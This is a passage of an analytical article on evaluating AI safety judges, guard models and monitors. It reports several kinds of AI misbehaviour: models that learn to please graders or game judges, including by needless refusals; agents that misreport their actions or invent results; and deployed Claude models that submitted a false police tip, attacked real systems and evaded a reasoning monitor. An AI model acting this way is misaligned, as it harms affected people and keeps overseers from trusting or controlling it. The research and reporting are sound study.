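Many of the trajectories above involve an attack or a malicious user. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) instead tests judges on agents that go wrong by themselves. In one example, an agent invents a hotel address after its lookup fails, and presents the address as confirmed. The benchmark's 596 trajectories average 24 steps.

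Six guard models have results on both HINTBench and R-Judge, although the two studies may have used different sizes of Qwen3Guard. The HINTBench figures below are for equal numbers of safe and unsafe trajectories, so guessing would score 50%.

| Guard model | R-Judge accuracy | HINTBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-Qwen2.5-7B | 91.7% | 51.8% |
| ShieldAgent | 81.0% | 54.1% |
| AgentDoG-Llama3.1-8B | 78.2% | 53.5% |
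| Llama Guard 3 8B | 61.2% | 51.0% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 47.7% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40.6% | 50.8% |

None of the guards is much better than chance on HINTBench, so R-Judge is a less useful guide to it than the rank correlation of 0.77 between the two columns would normally suggest. AgentDoG-Qwen2.5-7B flags nearly everything on HINTBench, and ShieldGemma flags almost nothing. The rank correlation doesn't show this because it depends only on the order of the scores, not on how good they are.

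General models did much better than the guards, with 84% for Kimi K2.5 and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the comparison favors the general models, because their prompt described the benchmark's five types of failure while each guard used its own standard prompt. *HINTBench* therefore presents the guards' results as a test of off-the-shelf use, not of what they could do after adaptation.

Two further tests in *HINTBench* changed the order again. Sixty of the trajectories reconstruct patterns found in audits of real office agents. On these, ShieldAgent tied with GPT-5.5 for first place, and its average F1 over the two classes was about 78%, compared with 53% on the synthetic trajectories. The researchers say sixty cases are too few for a stable ranking, but the difference in F1 is large.

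The other test gave judges unsafe trajectories only up to the first risky action, which is closer to the input a guardrail receives. Of the 12 general models with results in both conditions, GPT-5.5 ranked eighth on complete trajectories and first on partial ones, where it led by less than a tenth of a point. The best score fell from 80% on complete trajectories to 64% on partial ones.

### When disagreement counts against a score

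Benchmarks of different behaviors should disagree to some extent, just as a vision test and a driving test can rank the same people differently without either being wrong. Wang and colleagues make this point about their own results. They claim that one score can't replace another when a developer ranks models, but they don't claim that any of the four benchmarks is invalid.

In psychology, a test has convergent validity if its results correlate strongly with other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity if they correlate less strongly with tests of different things. By these standards, the near-zero correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm isn't a fault, since judging records and refusing harmful tasks are different activities. The conflict between AgentDojo and InjecAgent needs an explanation, because both test resistance to prompt injection. Any claim that a model is "safe"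 in general because it did well on one of these tests also needs justification.

Such conflicts appear to be common. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as bias or refusal. Rankings from benchmarks of the same safety concept were often only weakly correlated. Desai and colleagues interpret this cautiously, because two benchmarks may define bias in different but equally reasonable ways, and there is no validated benchmark to compare them with.

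A stronger reason to doubt a score is that it ranks models the way a test of something else does. Accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about social groups, is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. A company could therefore improve its reported bias score by making a model better at reasoning.

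Benchmarks can also agree because they score answers in the same way. In the study, some benchmarks correlated more strongly with others that used the same format than with others that measured the same concept.

This may affect the results of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026). The researchers estimated 134 models' abilities on eight safety benchmarks and looked for factors that could explain the correlations between benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variance between models and fitted badly. Three factors, which the researchers named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%.

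The first factor is consistent with what the benchmarks reward. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both reward refusing harmful requests, and their correlation is 0.89. Both have strong negative correlations (−0.67 to −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A developer can raise a model's scores on the first two by making it refuse more requests of every kind, but this lowers its score on OR-Bench-Hard.

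The contextual harm factor is harder to interpret. It consists of AdvBench, another test of refusing harmful requests, and Health-ORSC, a medical benchmark. These are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by string matching, which looks for set phrases in an answer. The factor could reflect a shared kind of harm, as its name suggests, or the shared scoring method. Rescoring both benchmarks with an LLM judge would help distinguish between these explanations.

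### Safety scores and general capability

The best-known argument that safety benchmarks measure something other than safety is *Safetywashing* (2024), in which Ren, Basart and colleagues compared models' safety scores with a general capability score. As Desai and colleagues summarize the result, many safety benchmarks ranked models in much the same order as general capability did. Developers could therefore present capability gains as progress in safety, hence the title.

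Later work suggests that the link with capability varies a lot between benchmarks and even between metrics. Wang and colleagues found that balanced accuracy on R-Judge correlated with MMLU at 0.71, compared with 0.16 for specificity. Such a link isn't necessarily a problem in a test of judges, because finding the harmful step in a long record takes knowledge and careful reading, and more capable models should be better at it. It would be more suspicious in a benchmark presented as a measure of how safely a model acts.

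Capability can also make a model less safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which could be judged worse than GPT-2 because it can help design weapons and GPT-2 can't. Conversely, an agent can look safe because it can't do the harmful task, which Li, Fung and colleagues describe as "security by incompetence". Reporting how well each agent does on comparable harmless tasks would help identify such cases, but 24 of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks they reviewed report only safety.

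The evidence on how models act is mixed. Among Wang and colleagues' first 21 models, more capable models did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks (correlation −0.44). After newer models brought the total to 40, that correlation was −0.16 (interval −0.54 to 0.22), and the correlation between capability and jailbreak safety went from 0.08 to 0.34. Neither change was statistically clear.

Capability doesn't determine the result. On a scale where 1 means a model never chose blackmail or leaks, o3-mini scored 0.99, Grok 4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek V3 scored 0.19, although all three have about the same capability score.

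## Experiments that optimize or select against a judge

If a judge's score rises under training or selection while an independent measure stalls or falls, that is evidence of a Goodhart effect. Disagreement between benchmarks isn't enough to show one, nor is a gap between a judge's score and the truth at one moment, since every judge makes errors even before training or selection.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) audits models that learn to satisfy an LLM judge. Each question has a reference answer that is withheld from the judge, the prompts and the training signal. During training, the researchers track the share of answers the judge accepts minus the model's true accuracy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a stricter definition of overoptimization, which requires the true reward to fall as the measured reward rises.

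### A learned reward pushed too far

The standard experiment comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper by three OpenAI researchers. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human labels are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on its labels. They then optimized a chatbot against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model. For the optimization, they used either reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot to earn more reward, or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

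The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized outputs have moved from the original chatbot's. The gold score then roughly follows

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α reflects the early gains and β how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is 1.25 at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 60,000 would raise the proxy score but lower the gold score to 1.16. The researchers proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with 60,000.

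Regressional Goodhart with normally distributed noise can't explain the fall in gold score, because the gold score would still rise with the proxy score. The researchers mainly blame extremal Goodhart, since optimization produced answers unlike those in the proxies' training data. Larger proxies and more training labels reduced the problem. Penalizing the chatbot for moving away from its original behavior helped no more than stopping optimization early.

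The gold model is still a model, so the experiment leaves out any difference between its preferences and what people actually want.

### LLM judges as the reward

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used LLM judges as the reward for solving school math problems with checkable answers. The judges saw each problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for a 0.5-billion-parameter model, which started at 33% accuracy on 200 held-out problems and trained for 150 steps.

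| Judge used as reward | Judge's AUROC before training | Answers accepted, before and after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 47%, 58% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 57%, 91% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 60%, 88% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 59%, 94% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 60%, 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 62%, 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 68%, 100% | 9% |
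| None (correct answers as reward) | | | 32% |

Before training, the Qwen2.5 3B judge accepted 57% of the answers, but only 33% were right, so its ordinary errors already produced a gap of 24 points. After training, the gap was 66 points, and the 42-point increase is the Goodhart effect.

The last row is a control. The model didn't improve even when its reward was based on the correct answers, so the judges don't explain the lack of progress, though they probably explain the large falls. The harm from training against judges is clearer in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It started at 61% and gained 5.4 points when its reward was based on the correct answers, but finished between 43% and 61% when trained against five different judges.

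The accepted wrong answers were usually fluent. In one, every step was right until the last, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

Accuracy on the training problems rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and judge, which could have hidden all this. Wang checked four of these combinations and found that the models' random samples had mostly just become more like their single most likely answers, which were no more accurate than before.

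A judge's test results before training predicted final accuracy fairly well. In the table, AUROC and final accuracy put 19 of the 21 pairs of judges in the same order (Kendall's tau of 0.81). That may not hold for other kinds of judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) repeated the 2022 design with gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and smaller Qwen3 models as the training judges, some of which reasoned before scoring. After fine-tuning, the reasoning and non-reasoning judges differed much less in how well they agreed with the gold judge, but they had very different effects as rewards. Models trained against non-reasoning judges earned rising scores from those judges but eventually falling scores from the gold judge. Models trained against reasoning judges scored very well with both.

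The models achieved this by learning to refuse requests and to argue convincingly that refusing was right, so the result is not a success for reasoning judges. The method also worked on GPT-4.1, the usual judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark. A Llama 3.1 8B model trained this way won about 90% of its creative writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a win rate that placed it above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini.

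The gold judge had the same weakness as the judges trained on its verdicts, so it was not an independent measure. Neither experiment trained a model specifically for safety, but a needless refusal might satisfy a safety judge even more easily, because refusals are usually safe.

### Training a model to follow its grader

A model can find a judge's weak spots by trial and error without having any concept of a judge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) tested for a more general tendency, which it calls reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, where the grader is whatever scores the model's outputs in training or in a test. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, such a model behaves identically to one that follows the developer's intentions, which makes reward-seeking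 hard to detect.

The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each copy then got a coding task and had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the task only by breaking that promise. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been less reliable, because the model might have disbelieved the statement or recognized a test.

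The models were saved intermediate versions (checkpoints) from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
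| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second honesty test, about falsifying regulatory reports, gave a similar result. The researchers also tested four checkpoints on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training when its preference conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Training had little effect when the conflict was between two of those other parties. This is good evidence that training made the models more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to any authority in the documents. The increase in the grader's influence was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two.

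Reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it expects its grader to reward. It is unclear how often this happens, because the evidence that this dependence grows during training comes from a single run and mostly from short coding tasks. Fine-tuning may also have had side effects. At the early checkpoint, promise-breaking became rarer after fine-tuning on either set of documents, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty.

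Højmark and colleagues argue that a reward-seeking model may score highly on alignment evaluations. A safety leaderboard could then place it next to a model that behaves just as well when no grader is present, and the scores alone wouldn't distinguish them. The experiment doesn't show that any published leaderboard is wrong, because they didn't compare released models or check whether a ranking predicted their behavior elsewhere.

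### Publishing only the best score

A developer can inflate a model's score without any training by testing several versions and publishing the best result. Suppose the judge would flag each of ten versions in 30% of cases in the long run. If each version is tested on its own random sample of 180 cases, its flagged rate has a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points from chance alone. The lowest of the ten rates is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations below 30%, so the developer can expect to publish a rate of about 25%.

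Suppose a rival submits one model with a long-run rate of 27%. If both developers had tested one version, the riskier model would have ranked ahead about 26% of the time. If its developer can choose from ten versions, it ranks ahead about 72% of the time. Testing the chosen version on 180 fresh cases would bring its expected measured rate back to 30%.

Versions differ in practice, so choosing the best one also brings some real improvement. If their long-run flag rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten will look about 7 points better than average. By the shrinkage formula from the theory of Goodhart's law, about 3.1 of those points are real and 3.9 are luck. The 3.1 points are real only in the sense that the same judge would flag fewer cases again, which could still reflect the judge's bias toward a style.

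Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots for general quality by people's votes. Some companies could test several versions privately and publish a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also has models on the leaderboard.)

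To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models ranked between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. This is right, but a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise.

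The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points (a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten versions). LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that this result depends on the assumed variation between versions and combines luck with the legitimate benefit of finding a better model. LMArena estimates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says this gain fades as new votes arrive.

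That estimate seems plausible. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical versions would score roughly 14 points too high on average. The intervals for the Cohere copies suggest far fewer votes, so chance could affect their scores more. Even 11 points could matter on a crowded leaderboard, but it is much less than the simulation suggests.

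LMArena said that any developer may test several versions. If a developer had tested more than ten in parallel, LMArena also planned to mark its model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Fresh votes help correct a score that was high by luck, but they don't reveal how the rejected versions scored. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that readers never see those scores, which would be useful information about how well a company builds models.

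Developers can also train on data from a leaderboard. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a model with different amounts of Chatbot Arena data. The win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70% Arena data, while MMLU scores stayed between 64% and 67%. This resembles a Goodhart effect, but MMLU mostly tests knowledge, so a model could give much better answers to chat questions without scoring higher on MMLU. LMArena also objects that an LLM scores Arena-Hard, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have preferred the new answers.

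### Guard models on public and new prompts

People can overfit a judge to a test in the same way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes developers who tuned a judge's prompt on 15 software directories until the judge matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full suite of 54 repositories, it matched them 51.9% of the time. If the 15 were part of the 54, the judge matched the labels on only about 16 of the other 39.

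Outsiders usually can't see which cases the developers of published guard models used, so one way to look for overfitting is to write new cases. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested whether guards could label prompts as harmful or harmless, using 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The table gives the published accuracy of nine guards and recall estimates calculated from the other published figures. Recall on the new prompts is a range because the results don't show how many of the ten harmless prompts each guard labeled correctly.

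| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Drop in points | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 82% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 48% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 49% | 19–26% |
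| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 33% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 50% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 22% | 19–27% |

When the guards are ranked by accuracy, their order on public prompts barely predicts their order on new ones. Of the 36 pairs of guards, 17 change order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.06. Qwen3Guard falls from first to fifth, and Llama Guard 3 1B rises from sixth to first.

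Part of this comes from the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. About 62% of the public prompts are harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones, so false alarms barely affect scores on the new set. A guard that flagged everything would score 93% on that set and beat all nine guards. The two guards that do best on the new prompts, Llama Guard 3 1B and Granite Guardian 3.2, are also the ones that wrongly flag about a third of harmless prompts. Young suggests that they may be better choices against new attacks, but their small drops are weak evidence for this.

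The mix of cases also explains nearly all of Llama Guard 3 8B's 26-point drop, since its recall was about equally poor on both sets. But the three guards that lead on public prompts did get worse at catching harmful prompts when the prompts were new, with recall at least 30 percentage points lower for each guard.

Test-set leakage could explain these losses, since developers may have trained the guards on the public prompts or close copies of them. But the new prompts are also harder. Many public prompts ask openly for something harmful, while the new ones often present the request as research, company business or a personal emergency. Young wrote the new prompts in styles expected to succeed, and acknowledges that the results can't prove leakage.

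Some of the new labels are debatable too. One of the "boundary cases", which the guards were apparently supposed to flag, is a question about which household chemicals people should never mix. A guard that passes this question may be following a more sensible policy than the one behind the label. The annotators agreed closely (kappa was 0.89), but their agreement doesn't show which policy is right.

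*GuardNet* (2026) reports a larger drop. A classifier from the company Protect AI had an F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and zero on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, where it caught none of the harmful ones. The overlap makes the perfect score hard to trust. The zero is less informative about leakage, because the classifier is designed to detect injected instructions and JailbreakBench's basic prompts are mostly plain requests.

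To separate leakage from difficulty, researchers would need to test guards on new prompts that match the public ones in style, subject and share of harmful cases. A guard that scored much lower on the new prompts would probably have learned the public test. If it scored equally well, the disguised requests would more likely be too hard for it.

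## Evidence from live and deployed systems

Even when researchers write new prompts to test a judge, they choose and label the cases in advance. In a live system, each step changes what the agent sees next, and often nobody checks whether any harm occurred.

### The same phone tasks, recorded and live

MobileRisk consists of recorded phone-agent trajectories, so Sun and colleagues tested whether its results carry over to live runs. A GPT-4o agent carried out 104 instructions in an Android emulator while detectors, including a hybrid that combines a judge with fixed rules, evaluated it in real time. Sun and colleagues then compared each detector's live accuracy with its accuracy on the recordings.

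| Backbone | Judge alone, recorded | Hybrid, recorded | Judge alone, live | Hybrid, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 48.6% | 60.6% | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.2% | 62.7% | 51.0% | 57.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.1% | 62.3% | 56.9% | 60.4% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the recordings closely approximate the live environment. This conclusion is reasonable for each accuracy taken separately, because none changed by more than 6 points and each has a sampling error of about 5 points.

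But the hybrid's advantage over the judge alone, which is the main reason to use it, was smaller live than on the recordings with all three backbones. In the order of the table, it fell from 12.0 to 2.0 points, from 10.5 to 6.2 and from 6.2 to 3.5. The backbones also ranked differently live. Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o as the best backbone for the hybrid, and GPT-4o mini overtook GPT-4o among the judges working alone.

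With only 104 instructions, all of this could be chance. GPT-4o's lead among the recorded hybrids was just 0.4 points. The three shrinking advantages also count as less than three separate pieces of evidence, because they come from the same instructions. The live results are compatible with a hybrid that keeps its whole advantage and with one that has none. (Most of the published accuracies don't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 104, so they may be averages over several runs.)

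The live test also left out some of the harms that matter most in use, because Sun and colleagues avoided side effects by excluding instructions that required creating an account or could affect other people. The test ran on an emulator, which doesn't have an owner's messages, contacts and bank account on it as a real phone would.

### Two institutes, twelve office tasks

Differences between test environments can also change the ranking of target models when the judge stays the same. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) describes a joint test that the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea ran on three agent models, labelled A, B and C.

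The 12 tasks involve no attacker. In one, an agent schedules a meeting with another company and emails everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes include a private reminder to consider suing that company, and the agent should send this reminder only to colleagues. In another task, a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and wants to know who supplies it and at what price.

Each institute designed six tasks, and both ran all 12 tasks ten times per model. They used the same judge model and yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an email disclosed a password, but each built its own software for running the agents, their tools and a simulated user. The table shows the percentage of runs that met every safety criterion or every correctness criterion.

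| Tasks and model | Fully safe, Singapore's runs | Fully safe, Korea's runs | Fully correct, Singapore's runs | Fully correct, Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's tasks, A | 52% | 57% | 38% | 42% |
| Singapore's tasks, B | 100% | 98% | 58% | 35% |
| Singapore's tasks, C | 55% | 47% | 50% | 43% |
| Korea's tasks, A | 46% | 40% | 71% | 70% |
| Korea's tasks, B | 60% | 53% | 75% | 67% |
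| Korea's tasks, C | 37% | 38% | 65% | 50% |

Model B was the safest on both sets of tasks in both institutes' runs. A and C swapped places on Singapore's tasks, but with about 60 runs each, chance could easily explain that. Correctness changed more: on Singapore's tasks, B went from being fully correct most often of the three models to least often, and its 23-point drop is larger than chance alone would usually produce. Baek and colleagues take the differences as a sign of how hard it is to reproduce results with independently built software.

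Some of the apparent safety came from agents that never reached the risky step. An agent that sends no email can't leak anything in one, so the judge marked the related safety criteria "not applicable" and the institutes left them out of the safety scores. For model C on Korea's tasks, the judge marked 19% of the safety criteria "not applicable" in Korea's runs but under 3% in Singapore's. Singapore also excluded 17 runs that hit a length limit, while Korea had no such runs.

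People then checked the judge's verdicts on one run for each combination of task and model, a total of 408 criteria per institute. They agreed with the judge on 405 criteria in Singapore's runs and 390 in Korea's. Baek and colleagues attribute this high agreement to the use of narrow, factual criteria.

Agreement on violations could be much lower than overall agreement, because most criteria were met. Across all of Korea's runs, the judge marked about 11% of the safety criteria as violated. At that rate, it would have marked about 22 of the 192 criteria in the checked sample. People disagreed with the judge on nine of the 192. If all nine were violations that the judge missed, it would have caught only about 70% of the violations in the sample.

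That is probably too pessimistic, since most disagreements were about interpretation. For example, one agent had to summarize a list of software issues without revealing any secrets in them, but it read only the titles. The judge counted this as safe handling of the secrets. The human reviewer chose "not applicable" because the agent had never seen the secrets.

Reading the agents' tool calls as well as their messages helped the judge catch false claims. One agent wrote in a welcome email that the employee handbook was attached, but the judge found no attachment in the tool call. In a refund task, an agent told a customer about internal risk flags on their account, then reported that it had kept the flags private, so a judge that relied on the agent's report would have passed the run.

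The test was more realistic than most because some of the tools were real services, including a Slack workspace where real people could see the agents' messages. But the model that served as the judge also simulated the users making the requests. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the simulated user started acting as an assistant. A few agents also noticed that a flight-booking site looked like a demo. One invented a reservation for that reason, then added the flights to a calendar.

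### A false tip to the police

Unlike in simulated tasks, there may be no one checking the result when a model acts on a live system. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases on real systems, some run by US government agencies. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around a web tool's limits. Anthropic says the cases identified so far had minimal real-world impact.

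In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, 2026, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and used the tip form to report seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. According to the company's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

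The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) describes as a complaint about the two months the company took to report the incident.

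Most of the delay seems to have come before Anthropic knew about the tip. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which cites the local television station 6abc, reports that the company found the tip in its test logs on September 28. If that date is right, 72 days passed before anyone noticed it and another nine before the police heard about it.

A safety judge may never have checked the run, so the delay isn't evidence that one misread it. If one had checked it, the verdict could have depended on the judge's instructions. A judge told to check only whether the agent had broken its rules might have passed the tip, since the rules allowed forms, but one told to check whether the agent had deceived anyone should have flagged it. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch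 behaviors like these" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

### Searching millions of transcripts

A month earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment of four more serious incidents, with more detail on how the company found them. All four happened in cybersecurity exercises in which a Claude model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they attacked real systems.

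Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from exercises in which it thought a model might have reached the internet. It had used an AI agent to find those transcripts, and the agent missed some. Staff came across the missing transcripts in August, while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident among them, from January. A better judge would not have caught this incident, because its transcript was not among those selected for scanning.

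The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

Finding all four known incidents is reassuring but is a weak test of recall. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Staff also knew about these four when they designed the search, so it may have been better at finding them than at finding unfamiliar ones.

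Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of behavior. The cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents, and the classifiers that block dangerous actions in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two.

Another new set of monitors reads a model's reasoning after the fact. These caught the other incidents but would have missed the one Anthropic considers most worrying, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the environment was a simulation, and the monitor accepted this.

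The monitor might have done better without the reasoning, but the comparison isn't conclusive because the monitors probably differ in other ways too. In Mohammadi's customer-support experiment, showing the judge every step made it much more accurate. Reasoning differs as evidence from a log of actions because it includes the model's own account of why the actions are acceptable.

People at Anthropic made a similar mistake. In its first report, in July, the company said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. After rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, the company decided that it had relied too much on the model's stated beliefs. Clearer evidence that the environment was real hardly changed Mythos 5's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

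These monitor results come from a developer testing its own systems on a handful of incidents it had already studied, so they are better evidence that the monitors can recognize those incidents than that they would catch new ones.

Anthropic's tests before release hadn't warned of behavior this severe. The company has since built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, in which that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the result implies for real systems, and says that building evaluations that represent how a model behaves in deployment is an open problem.

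### Flag rates and the harm that nobody flags

Developers sometimes publish how often their monitors find a problem. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates below 0.01% of completions (single model outputs) for getting around restrictions and below 0.0002% for unauthorized data transfers. These figures are secondhand and may not describe customers' use of the model.

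Rates this low can also be falsely reassuring, because an agent may produce hundreds of completions in one session. If a problem occurred independently in 0.01% of completions, about 2% of sessions with 200 completions would contain at least one. The share would be much lower if the problems were concentrated in a few sessions.

A monitor's flag rate doesn't include the harm it missed. Reviewers can estimate the monitor's precision by reading the cases it flagged, but to estimate its recall they have to find harm among the cases it passed, where harm is usually very rare.

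Suppose a service handles 10 million trajectories a month. Its judge flags 1,000 of them, and reviewers confirm that 500 are harmful. The reviewers then read 10,000 random trajectories that the judge passed and find no harm. At 95% confidence, the rate of harm among the passed trajectories is below about 0.03%, which allows up to 3,000 missed cases, so the judge's recall could be anywhere from 14% to 100%. To show that recall is at least 50%, the reviewers would have to read about 60,000 passed trajectories without finding any harm.

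They could save work by reading the passed trajectories that the judge rated most suspicious. This finds near misses efficiently, but it wouldn't help much with a case like the Mythos 5 incident if the monitor was confident that nothing was wrong.

A second monitor can help estimate how many incidents go undetected. If one monitor finds 60 real incidents, another finds 50, and 30 incidents appear in both sets, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30, or 100. Together the monitors found 80 incidents, so both missed about 20. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The method assumes that the monitors miss incidents independently, but safety judges often make the same errors. If both monitors missed another 100 incidents, the counts would be the same and the estimate would still be 100, half of the true total.

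Outside complaints could reveal some misses, but only if somebody notices the harm and can trace it to an AI system. The false tip went into a spam folder, and the police learned its source only because Anthropic told them. False alarms can also be hard to verify. Once a guardrail blocks an action, nobody can observe what the action would have done, so reviewers have to guess whether it was dangerous.

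None of these live tests and incident reports links a judge's benchmark rank to how much harm occurs in real use. Sun and colleagues compared several judges live, but in an emulator. The two institutes used one judge throughout, and Anthropic compared its monitors on a few known incidents. To establish a link, a company would have to run several judges with known benchmark ranks on the same live traffic and count the harm independently of the judges. It could, for example, have people investigate a large random sample of completed tasks and contact those affected.
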